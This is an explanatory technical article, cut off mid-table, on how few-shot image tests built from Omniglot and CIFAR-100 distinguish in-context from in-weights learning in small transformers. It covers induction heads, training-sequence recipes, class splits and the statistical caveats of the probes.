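# Omniglot and CIFAR-100 few-shot tests for telling in-context learning from in-weights learning

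## Two ways a model can answer, and why few-shot images can separate them

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes the weights through gradient updates. In each update, the network makes a prediction, a formula scores the error, and every weight moves a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the input still varies from one use to the next. The input can include examples placed before the question, which are called the context.

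A transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, can answer in two ways. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations that training stored in the weights. In-context learning (ICL) means answering from examples in the current input, with no change to the weights. A model that translates a common French word is presumably using its weights. If a prompt makes up a word, defines it and asks for a sentence containing it, the model has to rely at least partly on the definition in the prompt.

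In-context learning and in-weights learning can produce the same correct answer, so the answer alone may not show which one a model used. In the Omniglot and CIFAR-100 few-shot tests, researchers tell them apart by training a small transformer on sequences of labelled images and then testing it on sequences that only one of the two strategies can solve. Most of this work uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, but *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) extends the design to CIFAR-100 and other photographic datasets.

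### Why language models make poor test subjects

In-context learning became famous with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in the prompt and found that the model could often continue the pattern without gradient updates. They said they did not know how much the model was learning new tasks from the prompt rather than recognising tasks it had met in training. They thought the answer varied by task, since GPT-3 must have learned translation during training but probably learned to use nonsense words from the prompt.

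Checking the training data is hard. Brown and colleagues tried to delete benchmark questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of the overlap in place, and retraining would have cost too much. So they made a clean version of each benchmark, dropping roughly every item that shared a run of thirteen words with the training text, and compared scores. Most scores hardly changed. On the Winograd benchmark, which tests what a pronoun refers to, they flagged 45% of the items, and the model scored 2.6% lower on the rest. They also found 132 of the problems in the training text in another format. They noted that the comparison is imperfect because the clean items might be easier or harder than the others.

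Outsiders studying a closed model do not have its training data, so they must infer contamination from its behaviour. Those signals can be weak, according to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026). *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) offers a more promising method, which puts other items from a dataset before the item under test and records whether the model's confidence rises or falls. The extra examples usually raise confidence on unseen data and may lower it on memorised data. Across 13 models with known training data, the resulting score separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly. But the score applies to a whole dataset, so it cannot trace a single correct answer to its source, and training on closely related material can also raise it.

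Overlapping text is only part of the difficulty. A model that has never seen a particular restaurant review has seen many others, and can classify a new one as positive or negative without help from the prompt. Arbitrary labels solve part of this problem. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave language models a dozen sentences, with pleasant ones labelled "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". The models could not have learned that pairing in training, so the label must come from the prompt. But the ability to recognise a rude waiter as unpleasant still comes from the weights. To separate in-context from in-weights learning more cleanly, the experimenter needs to know everything the model has seen.

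### What a set of handwritten characters offers

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum released Omniglot, a dataset from cognitive science, in 2015 to study how people and machines learn a new concept from a single example (*The Omniglot challenge*, 2019). It contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. Each character is called a class, and each drawing an exemplar. Most image datasets have fewer classes and more images of each. The usual version of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes with about 1,200 images each.

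*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) calls the standard test on such data N-way k-shot. The model gets k labelled images from each of N classes and must then assign a further image, the query, to one of those classes. In a 5-way 1-shot test, the model sees five labelled images, one per class, and random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

Having a complete list of classes is a great advantage for separating learning in context from learning in weights. A network that starts from random weights and trains only on Omniglot has no other source of knowledge about the characters. Some later studies use an image encoder (the part that turns a picture into a vector) already trained on ImageNet, which adds outside knowledge of shapes but not of which label goes with which character. The labels are arbitrary integers. Nothing about a character's shape suggests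 the number 23, so a model that reliably answers 23 has either stored the pairing in its weights or taken it from the context.

Having many classes with few exemplars each also helps. Each class appears rarely, so the model is slow to memorise its label and still benefits from using the context. Experimenters can also withhold some classes from training entirely and still have enough to train on. When a model correctly labels images from a held-out class, it cannot be recalling the label, because it learned none for that class in training. The class may still be partly familiar, since its strokes resemble those of other characters.

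### One training sequence, two routes to the answer

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design that most later work follows. Transformers work on sequences of vectors, so an image encoder converts each picture to a vector, and a lookup table with learned entries does the same for each integer label. The transformer then receives a sequence of eight images, each followed by its label, and a final query image without a label. The training loss depends only on the model's prediction of the query image's label.

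Suppose training always pairs character X with 23 and character Y with 24. A shortened sequence might show X, 23, Y, 24 and then a new drawing of X. A model can answer 23 because it has stored the pairing of X with 23, or because it found the other X in the context and copied the label beside it. Correct answers on such sequences can't show which it did.

Changing the context does reveal it:

| Context | Query | Answer from the weights | Answer from the context |
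|---|---|---|---|
| X is 23, Y is 24 (as in training) | X | 23 | 23 |
| X is 0, Y is 1 | X | 23 | 0 |
| V is 31, W is 7 (as in training) | X | 23 | nothing to match |

In the second row, only a model that uses the context answers 0. The context doesn't help in the third row, so a model needs an association stored in its weights to answer 23.

In symbols, let $g(c)$ be the label that training attaches to class $c$, and let the context contain pairs with classes $c_i$ and labels $y_i$. For a query of class $c_q$, the weights strategy outputs $g(c_q)$, while the context strategy finds the pair with $c_i = c_q$ and outputs $y_i$. During training, $y_i$ always equals $g(c_i)$, so the two outputs are equal whenever there is a match. A test can separate the strategies by giving the context a different labelling $h$, so that the context strategy outputs $h(c_q)$ and the weights strategy still outputs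 $g(c_q)$.

The sequence in the second row is deliberately ambiguous, so the model's answer shows which kind of learning it is biased toward. Chan and colleagues say that neither kind is correct as such, so 23 is not a wrong answer. Their usual version of the test replaces X and Y with held-out classes, which have no stored label to compete with the one in the context. This version measures whether the model can use the context at all, rather than which source it relies on when both are available. They also ran it on training classes and got similar results, with slightly higher accuracy.

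### The induction head

A transformer can find "another X" in its context using two attention heads in succession. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a sequence. For each position, a head computes a match score with each earlier position, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and copies a mixture of the earlier content in those proportions.

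In the sequence X, 23, Y, 24, X, the final X is the query. In the first step, a head in an early layer copies information about each image into the label position that follows it, so the position holding 23 also contains information about X, and the position holding 24 contains information about Y. In the second step, a head in a later layer finds the label position whose image information matches the query, which is the one holding 23, and copies that label to the output. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the label and the query initially have nothing in common, so the second step has nothing to match on without the first.

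The second of these heads is the induction head, although people often use the name for the pair. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes it in language models, where it completes repeated text. If B followed A earlier, the head makes B more likely after the next A. Matching is a bit harder with images because the query is usually a different drawing of the character. The head has to match by class, and the image encoder limits how well it can do so.

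Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tracked how induction heads formed in a two-layer transformer trained on 2-way 1-shot Omniglot sequences. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a while because the network had learned to limit its answers to the two labels in the context, but not to choose the correct one. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as the induction heads appeared, and the ability generalized to held-out characters. However, their main experiments used only one exemplar per class, so the query was an exact copy of an image in the context, the easiest kind of match.

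Theory gives a similar picture. Muşat and colleagues replaced images and labels with random vectors and found that only three quantities grow large during training. One links each label to the item before it, one links the query to the right label, and one sends that label to the output. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) finds the same three in a setting where memorising also helps, plus a fourth that links an item directly to its stored partner, so ICL and IWL use separate mechanisms in that simplified setting.

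Trained networks can also combine the two strategies. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found a hybrid on Omniglot sequences, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which uses stored associations to choose among the labels present in the context. It shares its second-layer heads with the induction circuit. The two-way split is therefore best treated as a first approximation. It does seem to apply to some extent beyond toy models, since Gao and Gao found a version of the same lookup in language models with three to four billion weights. In those models, each label position stores the class of the sentence before it, and later heads match the query's class against these stored classes.

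### Fixed labels, shuffled labels and the mixture

Ordinary supervised training keeps each class's label fixed and supplies no helpful context, so the network has to store everything it learns about labels in its weights.

Few-shot meta-training prevents a model from answering that way. In 2016 two papers from Google DeepMind applied it to Omniglot. In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) divided training into short episodes and shuffled the labels between episodes so that the network could not slowly store the pairings of classes and labels in its weights. The best a network can do in such an episode is guess when a class first appears and remember its label from then on. With five held-out classes per episode, their network reached 82.8% accuracy on the second example of a class and 98.1% by the tenth. It also scored 36.4% on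 the first example, where random guessing gives 20%, apparently by avoiding labels already assigned to other classes.

Vinyals and colleagues built the lookup directly into their network. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the labels in the context,

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i a(\hat{x}, x_i)\, y_i$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the query, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the labelled images and their labels, and $a$ is larger the more alike two images are. This is close to what an induction head does, except that a transformer has to discover it during training. The network scored 98.1% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot.

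Researchers didn't need a special test to tell which strategy these systems used, because their training allowed only one. GPT-3 was puzzling because it learned from context even though no one had shuffled its labels and words mostly keep their meanings from one page to the next. Chan and colleagues suspected that the statistics of natural text were responsible. Words recur with fairly stable meanings, as classes do in supervised training, but a rare word tends to appear several times in one passage and then disappear, which is more like a meta-training episode.

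Their training data imitates this mixture. Each class keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can answer by memorising the labels. In a chosen share of the sequences, which they call bursty, the query's class also appears in the context, so the model can copy the label from there instead. The experimenter can then vary the data and see which strategy the model uses.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare ordinary transformers with ones that reuse layers, either by copying them partway through training or by applying the same ones repeatedly. When labels were reassigned in every sequence, all the models reached nearly 100% on in-context learning and differed only in how soon they did. With fixed labels and a match always available in the context, the models that reused layers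 kept more in-context learning than an ordinary transformer of the same depth, and learned less in their weights. Training only on reassigned labels would not have revealed this difference.

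## The datasets, their class splits, and how new the held-out classes are

A model has no stored labels for held-out classes, but some of these classes differ more from its training data than others. A Greek letter is less new to a model trained on the rest of the Greek alphabet than to one trained only on Korean and Hebrew. The way experimenters split the data therefore partly determines how much we can conclude from a correct answer.

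### Omniglot and its official split

Lake and colleagues collected the drawings of Omniglot's 1,623 characters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The dataset includes the path and timing of the pen strokes as well as the finished pictures. Studies of in-context learning use only the pictures, which are greyscale and 105 by 105 pixels.

*Omniglot data set for one-shot learning*, the guide to the data, divides the 50 alphabets into a background set of 30 and an evaluation set of 20. A model may learn about characters in general only from the background set, and the test questions come from the evaluation set. TensorFlow, a software library that also distributes Omniglot, lists 19,280 images in the background set and 13,180 in the evaluation set. At 20 images per character, that makes 964 and 659 characters. Under this split, both the test characters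 and their alphabets are new to the model. Two smaller background sets of five alphabets each, with 136 and 156 characters, are meant to be closer to an adult's experience of writing.

The original test was 20-way 1-shot, with all 20 characters from the same alphabet. People had an error rate of at most 4.5%. Vinyals and colleagues later made an easier version, in which the characters come from different alphabets. They also trained on more characters, 1,200 from 40 alphabets, and turned these into 4,800 classes by rotating each one in steps of 90 degrees. Prototypical networks, which assign a query to the class with the most similar average, had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier version. When Lake and colleagues retrained them for the original test, the error rate was 13.7%, or 6.0% with rotated characters added to the training set. With only five background alphabets, it was about 30%.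 Accuracy on held-out Omniglot characters therefore depends heavily on which characters the model has to tell apart and how many it trained on. The easier split is now common and is the default in Torchmeta's *Omniglot*, a ready-made version for few-shot research.

### CIFAR-100 and other natural images

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 600 in each of 100 classes. The classes fall into 20 superclasses of five. The flowers superclass, for example, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips.

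Few-shot researchers use two versions of CIFAR-100, with the same photographs but different class splits. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues introduced CIFAR-FS in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (2019). They assigned the classes at random, 64 to training, 16 to validation (for tuning the model before the final test) and 20 to testing. Oreshkin and colleagues introduced FC100 in *TADAM* (2018) and kept all the classes in a superclass together, so if roses are in the test set, tulips are too, and the model has not trained on any flowers.

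Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Across Modalities*, the journal version of *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, follow CIFAR-FS. They hold out its 20 test classes and train on the other 80, which presumably combines its training and validation classes. They also use three other collections:

- Caltech-101 has 101 classes of objects with between 40 and 800 images each, though most have about 50.
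- DTD has 5,640 photographs of textures in 47 classes.
- ImageNet supplies between 15 and 950 classes for training. They use only 100 training images per class, or 250 when there are 15 classes.

In one set of experiments in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) replaced the drawings with the vectors that the language model LLaMA uses to represent words and pieces of words. They grouped similar vectors into 3,200 classes of five and trained a small transformer on them.

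### How the studies divide the classes

The Omniglot studies hold out very few classes. This leaves more for training, which generally favours in-context learning. The last column of the table gives the number of different pairs the held-out classes can form, because the most common test uses two classes at a time.

| Study | Images | Training classes | Remaining classes | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
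| Chan and colleagues | Omniglot | 1,600 | 23 | 253 |
| Chan and colleagues | Omniglot, rotated and flipped | 12,800 | 184 | 16,836 |
| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | Omniglot, rotated and flipped | 12,800 | 184 | 16,836 |
| Kapl and colleagues | Omniglot | 1,613 | 10 | 45 |
| Bratulić and colleagues | Omniglot | 1,600 | 23 | 253 |
| Bratulić and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 80 | 20 | 190 |
| Bratulić and colleagues | Caltech-101 | 91 | 10 | 45 |
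| Bratulić and colleagues | DTD | 37 | 10 | 45 |
| Bratulić and colleagues | ImageNet | 15 to 950 | 10 | 45 |

None of the Omniglot rows uses the official split. Kapl and colleagues merge the background and evaluation sets, then hold out ten characters. Bratulić and colleagues hold out 23 of the 659 characters in the official evaluation set and add the other 636 to the 964 background characters, which gives 1,600 training classes. A held-out character therefore almost always has other characters from its alphabet in the training set.

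The larger class counts come from transforming the drawings. Chan and colleagues rotated each character to four positions and mirrored each rotation, which gives eight versions of every character and 12,984 classes.

### New classes and new drawings

Researchers use held-out classes to test in-context learning, usually with an ICL probe, which assigns the labels 0 and 1 to two classes at random in each sequence. Held-out exemplars, which are new examples of training classes, matter for the in-weights learning (IWL) probe, which tests whether the model gives a training class its usual label when the context contains no example of that class. The model can pass by remembering a particular drawing if the query comes from the training set, but it has to recognise the character if the query is a new drawing.

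In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić and colleagues use 18 of each Omniglot character's 20 drawings for training and the other two for testing. For CIFAR-100, they set aside 10% of the photographs.

The other studies seem to test IWL on drawings already used in training. In 2023 Singh and colleagues counted 32,000 image-label pairs in their Omniglot training data, which is all 20 drawings of each of the 1,600 characters, so none remain for a test. Chan and colleagues also train on all 20 in their standard setup, and the guide to their code, Google DeepMind's *Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, describes splitting the classes but not the drawings. Kapl and colleagues also describe only a split by class. In these three studies, a high IWL score could come from recognising characters, remembering individual drawings, or both.

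Memorizing the pictures is quite feasible at this scale. In the longest runs by Kapl and colleagues, the model answers 32 queries per step for 40 million steps, or 1.28 billion queries. These are spread over 32,260 drawings, so each drawing is the query almost 40,000 times. A run of 500,000 steps by Bratulić and colleagues, with 16 queries per step, uses each Omniglot training drawing about 280 times. Storage isn't an obvious obstacle either. Each of 1,600 labels takes about 10.6 bits to specify, so labels for all 32,000 drawings would take about 340,000 bits, while the 12-layer model that Singh and colleagues used in 2023 has about 893,000 weights, according to their code guide, *In context learning dynamics in transformers*.

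In-weights learning (IWL) scores are not directly comparable if one study tests on training drawings and another on new drawings of the same characters. The same model would probably score higher on its training drawings, and the gap could grow as training continues. If a model's IWL score rises late in training, it may have learned the characters better or just memorised more pictures. Testing on both kinds of drawing would distinguish these explanations, and would require holding out only a couple of drawings per character.

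Singh and colleagues did something similar in their 2024 study of induction heads, though for in-context learning. They trained on one drawing per character and used four others for one of their tests, as *In context learning dynamics in transformers* explains. They also held out some characters, so they could test the model separately on new drawings of familiar characters and on new characters.

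### Ten thousand sequences from ten characters

The class split also determines how varied the test is. With $n$ held-out classes there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 23 classes give 253 pairs, 20 give 190 and ten give 45. Kapl and colleagues test on 10,000 sequences from ten characters, so on average each pair appears in about 222 sequences and each character in one sequence out of five. Bratulić and colleagues also use 10,000 sequences, or about 40 per pair for Omniglot, with 23 held-out classes, and 53 for CIFAR-100, with 20. They also run a 4-way 2-shot test. Twenty-three classes give 8,855 sets of four, 20 give 4,845 and ten give 210.

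The sequences rarely repeat. For one pair of Omniglot characters, there are about 750 million ways to choose four context drawings of each and a query, ignoring order. But testing on new drawings of the same ten characters doesn't measure how well the model would do on an eleventh character.

If a model is right on 90% of 10,000 independent sequences, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. That is a fair measure of the uncertainty about its accuracy on the ten held-out characters. Its accuracy on characters in general is more uncertain, because some characters are easier to match and the ten held out may happen to be easy ones.

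A simple model gives an idea of the size. Suppose the accuracy on a pair of classes $a$ and $b$ is

$$\mu + u_a + u_b$$

where $\mu$ is the average accuracy and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the amounts by which each class raises or lowers it. Let these amounts vary between classes with standard deviation $\sigma$. In an average over all pairs, each class has a weight of $2/n$, so the standard error from the choice of classes is

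$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 3 percentage points (a made-up figure), the standard error is 1.9 points with ten held-out classes and about 1.3 points with 20 or 23. Both are several times larger than the 0.3-point error from sampling sequences, and adding more sequences does not reduce them.

The published error bars don't include variation from the choice of held-out characters. Kapl and colleagues show the standard error across four or eight training runs, which differ in their random initial weights and sequences but all use the same ten held-out characters. Bratulić and colleagues average three runs and also choose their held-out Omniglot characters once.

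The choice of held-out classes matters less for comparisons within a study than for absolute scores or for comparisons between papers, such as a score on ten characters in one and a score on 23 in another. Kapl and colleagues test a looped model and an ordinary one on the same ten characters, so an easy set raises both scores and has little effect on the difference between them, unless some characters suit one kind of model better. Choosing a different held-out set for each run would include this variation in the error bars with almost no extra work.

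### How familiar is a held-out class?

Even a class with no images in training can resemble classes the model has learned well. In the Omniglot studies above, characters from the same alphabet appear on both sides of the split. Each person also drew many characters of an alphabet, so the handwriting in a held-out character's images usually appears in the training set too.

Characters from different alphabets can also look the same. Latin o and Greek omicron are separate classes in Omniglot, but no model could reliably tell them apart by shape. If one is in training and the other is held out, the held-out class has a new label but a shape the model has already seen.

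Random splits make the test easier because most pairs of characters come from different alphabets. If the 50 alphabets were equally large, two random Omniglot characters would share an alphabet about 2% of the time, compared with about 5% for two characters from the official evaluation set, which has 20 alphabets. Both figures are somewhat higher in practice because the alphabets differ in size. With either split, the ICL probes seldom require the fine distinctions of the original Omniglot test, and they usually offer two choices instead of 20, so a model with a near-perfect score might still confuse similar letters.

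Because rotated and flipped versions of a character count as separate classes, a held-out class may be a transformed version of a training class. Chan and colleagues made sure that their held-out set contained no transformed versions of training images. Their class counts are consistent with keeping all eight versions of a character together, since 12,800 is eight times 1,600 and 184 is eight times 23. In their 2025 paper, Singh and colleagues instead trained on a random 12,800 of the 12,984 classes. If they drew the classes independently of which character each came from, a remaining class would have, on average, 6.9 of its seven other versions in training, so the remaining classes would be poor examples of new characters. This may not have affected their results, because they describe their ICL probe as replacing the training labels with 0 and 1, and the argument for the probe does not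 depend on the classes being new.

Symmetric characters cause the other problem, which affects training even when the split is clean. A capital A looks the same in a mirror, so its eight versions amount to four shapes, each with two labels. A plain circle has one shape with eight labels. A model that relies on its weights can do no better than 50% on a new drawing of the A and 12.5% on a new circle, whereas a model that copies the label from the context can still get both right. Chan and colleagues warn that this may push models trained on 12,800 classes further towards in-context learning. The 1,600-class and 12,800-class training sets therefore differ in label ambiguity as well as in the number of classes.

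In CIFAR-FS, a held-out class's familiar relatives are the other classes in its superclass. If roses are held out, for example, the model has probably trained on tulips or sunflowers. When 20 of the 100 classes are held out at random, the chance that a given held-out class has none of its four relatives in training is about one in a thousand. FC100 deliberately keeps these relatives out of training, so it would be a stricter test of whether a model can match kinds of object it has never seen.

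FC100 would also be a harder test because more of its test classes share a superclass. Its 20 test classes make up four complete superclasses, so 40 of their 190 pairs (21%) come from the same superclass, compared with about eight (4%) for a random choice of 20 classes. If a model did worse on FC100 than on CIFAR-FS, the classes could be either less familiar or more alike. Scoring pairs within and between superclasses separately would help to tell which explanation is right.

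Barz and Denzler (2020) found in *Do We Train on Test Data?* that about 10% of CIFAR-100's official test images have a near-copy in the official training set. Such near-copies mostly affect the IWL probe. If a similar share of the photographs that Bratulić and colleagues set aside have near-copies in training, memorizing particular pictures could add up to about ten percentage points to the IWL score. The effect on the 2-way ICL probe must be tiny, because even if every photograph had one near-copy in its class, that copy would be among the four context images of the query's class in only about 0.7% of sequences.

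A pretrained image encoder may already have trained on the held-out classes. In 2025 Singh and colleagues used an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. For Omniglot, this adds little beyond a general knowledge of shapes, but for CIFAR-100 it would leak information about held-out classes. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 both contain leopards, for instance, so the encoder would already have trained on leopards even if they were held out of the transformer's training. Bratulić and colleagues avoid this in their main experiments by training the encoder from scratch along with the transformer.

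### Random labels do most of the work

None of these overlaps can reveal the answer in an ICL probe. A held-out omicron is labeled 0 in one sequence and 1 in the next, so knowing that it looks like a Latin o, which had the label 571 in training, doesn't help.

The argument is simple enough to state exactly. Suppose a model answers from the query image $q$ and its weights, without using the pairings in the context. Its answer is then some function $f(q)$, which is either 0 or 1. The experimenter assigns the true label $h(q)$ by a coin toss that has nothing to do with the image, so

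$$P\big(f(q) = h(q)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is true for any $f$, however much the model has memorised. It also holds for the hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning, because the labels in the context are always 0 and 1 and don't indicate which one is correct. With $N$ classes the same reasoning gives $1/N$. A model that reliably does better than this must be using the pairings of images and labels in the context.

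None of this requires new classes. In 2023, Singh and colleagues justified their ICL probe on the same grounds, saying that the labels 0 and 1 were not associated with the images in training, so the model had to use the context.

Chan and colleagues compared scores on training and held-out classes while varying the burstiness of the training data, the number of classes, the number of labels per class and the variation within each class. Scores on training classes were only slightly higher throughout. The gap should have been large if familiarity with the characters were responsible for most of the in-context learning.

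Cancellation between two larger effects seems unlikely to explain much of the small gap. Familiarity might help the model match a training character, and the character's old label might interfere. But the score compares only the model's preference for 0 and 1, so an old label such as 571 can't win. Only the two training classes usually labeled 0 and 1 have a directly competing answer. Old associations might still interfere less directly with the model's use of the context.

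### What a new class still adds

Tests with random labels show that the model takes the label from the context, but not how it selects the context image to take it from. Suppose the context contains one drawing of X with the label 0, and the query is another drawing of X. If X is a training class, the model may classify both drawings as the character labelled 23 in training, and copy the 0 because they match. The answer comes from the context, but the match relies on a category stored in the weights. The model has no such category for a held-out class, so it has to match the two drawings by more general features of their shape.

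Held-out classes therefore test whether the matching works beyond the categories that the model has learned. Overlaps with the training classes can weaken this test. A model that knows the Latin o may well treat an omicron as one, and so match two omicrons using a stored category. Training classes from the same alphabet or superclass could help in a weaker way, by teaching the encoder which features to pay attention to. Such help makes the matching more accurate without providing any labels, so it can inflate an ICL score but can't produce one on its own.

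The comparison by Chan and colleagues suggests that learned categories add little to the matching in Omniglot. Learned categories could be much more useful in CIFAR-100, because two photographs of a leopard may have few pixels or outlines in common, whereas two drawings of a character usually share most of their strokes. Bratulić and colleagues run their ICL probe only on held-out classes. Also running it on new photographs from the 80 training classes would show how much the matching depends on having learned the category.

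Some researchers had suggested that language models do not really learn from the examples in a prompt and only draw on similar ones from training. Chan and colleagues present their results on held-out characters as evidence against this as a general account, because their models handled classes that had never been in training. Random labels alone could not provide this evidence. The overlap between alphabets weakens it a little, since the characters were not wholly unfamiliar. Only the images are new, and the labels 0 and 1 both occur in training, so the probe does not test whether a model can learn to use a new label.

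## Building the training sequences and the test probes

A model must be able to predict the labels in the training sequences by either in-context or in-weights learning, and the experimenter then uses test sequences to distinguish the two. Training and test sequences have the same form and differ only in which images and labels the experimenter chooses.

### The training recipe

Chan and colleagues introduced the standard recipe, and Kapl and colleagues describe it most explicitly:

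1. Pick two training classes at random. One is the query class and the other is the distractor class.
2. Take three exemplars of each class for the context, and one more exemplar of the query class for the query.
3. Add two other images from the training set.
4. Give all eight context images their usual labels and shuffle the pairs.
5. Put the query image at the end, without a label.

This makes 17 tokens, or items in the sequence: eight images, eight labels and the query. The model gives a probability to every label in the training set, and the loss is the cross-entropy

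$$-\log p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of the query's correct label $y$. The loss is zero if the model is certain and right, and about 7.4 if it spreads its probability evenly over 1,600 labels.

Without the distractor, the query's label would be the only one to appear three times, and a model could get every training sequence right by counting labels, without using the images. With the distractor, counting only narrows the choice to two labels. A model that splits its probability evenly between them gets half the sequences right and has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. To do better, it has to use the query image. Shuffling stops the model from finding the answer by its position.

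A model can't realistically memorise whole sequences. Singh and colleagues (2023) calculate that the recipe can produce about $1.9 \times 10^{27}$ different sequences from 1,600 classes. Their longest runs use 1.6 billion sequences, from 50 million steps of 32 sequences each.

In step 2, Kapl and colleagues never use the same drawing twice in a sequence, so the query always differs from the context images of its class. The 2023 count is instead based on nine independently chosen images. If that study also sampled images independently, the query is an exact copy of one of its three context images in about 14% of sequences, since $1 - (19/20)^3 \approx 0.14$. Exact copies are much easier to match than two people's drawings of the same character.

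Sequences built by this recipe are called bursty. In many experiments, Chan and colleagues mix in non-bursty sequences, with all images drawn at random. With 1,600 classes, such a context contains the query's class only about 0.5% of the time, so the model almost always needs its weights to answer. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* uses a slightly stricter version, with nine different classes in every non-bursty sequence. p(bursty) is the share of training sequences that are bursty. Chan and colleagues set it to 0.9 in most of their experiments on other properties of the data. Kapl and colleagues set it to 1 in their main experiments, as do Singh and colleagues in their 2023 study.

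### The default model

The standard model encodes images with a small ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network. Its transformer has 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and a width of 64, so each position in the sequence carries a vector of 64 numbers.

The encoder, the table of label vectors and the transformer all start from random weights and train together. "In-weights" learning therefore includes whatever the encoder learns. The encoder could learn to place all drawings of a character close together, which would help the model both recall the character's label and match the query to the context.

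The transformer is causal, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Because each label comes after its image, the label's position can collect information about the image, as an induction head requires. Matching each label to the image just before it also requires information about order, so the researchers add a fixed pattern of sine waves to the vectors to mark their positions.

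Chan and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rose for the first 4,000 steps and then fell as the inverse square root of the step number. Singh and colleagues kept this schedule in 2023 but trained up to 100 times longer.

### Two strategies with the same loss

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, a separate study from the one that introduced the recipe, define the two strategies formally. A pure in-weights predictor $g$ depends only on the query. It amounts to a table with one entry per image. A pure in-context predictor $h$ outputs a weighted mixture of the labels in the context, plus a little probability spread over all labels to keep the loss finite. Their model combines the two:

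$$f = \alpha g + (1 - \alpha) h$$

Here $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and can differ from one sequence to the next.

Let $p_g$ and $p_h$ be the probabilities that the two predictors give the correct label. The loss is then

$$-\log\big(\alpha p_g + (1-\alpha) p_h\big)$$

If $p_g$ and $p_h$ are both 0.99, the loss is about 0.01 for any $\alpha$. A model that only recalls, a model that only looks things up, and any mixture of the two have the same loss, so we can't tell from the training loss which strategy a model uses.

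Each strategy can get there on its own. The weights strategy has to learn 1,600 labels, which is feasible for a network of this size. For the context strategy, suppose the model weights the context labels by how well their images match the query, and that matching images score $s$ higher than the other five. Leaving out the small spread over all labels, the correct label gets the probability

$$p_h = \frac{3e^s}{3e^s + 5}$$

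This value is 3/8 with no ability to match ($s = 0$) and about 0.99 at $s = 5$. The context strategy requires only a general ability to recognize which drawings look alike, with no knowledge of any particular label.

In-context and in-weights learning have the same loss only when p(bursty) is 1. On a non-bursty sequence, a model that uses only the context can do little better than guess among 1,600 labels, for a loss of about 7.4. If 10% of the sequences are non-bursty, its average loss can't go below about 0.74, even if it is perfect on the rest. Some in-weights learning therefore always lowers the loss unless every sequence is bursty, in which case the task doesn't require it.

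### Reassigning the labels

Few-shot meta-training reassigns the labels in every sequence, so a model that ignores the context can't beat chance. The same limit applies to its training loss. If a coin toss decides whether X is 0 or 1, and the model always gives label 0 the probability $p$, its average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

A model that relies only on memorised labels has its lowest loss at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where the loss equals $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A model that reads the labels from the context can bring the loss close to zero.

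Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call such tasks mutually exclusive because no single fixed rule from images to labels can solve them all. They point out that most meta-learning methods implicitly depend on this property. To remove it, they gave each Omniglot character a fixed label and trained a network with MAML, a method that adapts to each new task by taking a few gradient steps on its labelled examples. The network reached 99.2% accuracy on the training tasks before adapting, so it did not need the examples. On new characters it scored 7.8%, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 labels.

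MAML adapts by changing the weights, so it isn't in-context learning in the sense used here. But it has the same problem that a network may never learn to use the examples if it can solve the training tasks by recalling labels. Yin and colleagues treat this as a failure to prevent, whereas Chan and colleagues deliberately leave it possible.

Chan and colleagues neither reassign labels nor use new classes in every episode. Either method can rule out recall, the second because no class appears often enough for the model to store its label.

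Reassigning labels removes only the stored link between a character and its label, and the model still learns much else in its weights. In the version by Kapl and colleagues, the only correct answers are 0 and 1, but the model has 1,623 possible outputs. It has to learn in its weights to ignore the other 1,621, as well as how to compare drawings.

### Four probes

The table shows one training sequence and the four probes. Letters stand for characters and numbers for their labels, as in the abbreviated examples from Singh and colleagues (2023). In training, X always has the label 23 and Y the label 24.

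| Sequence | Context | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
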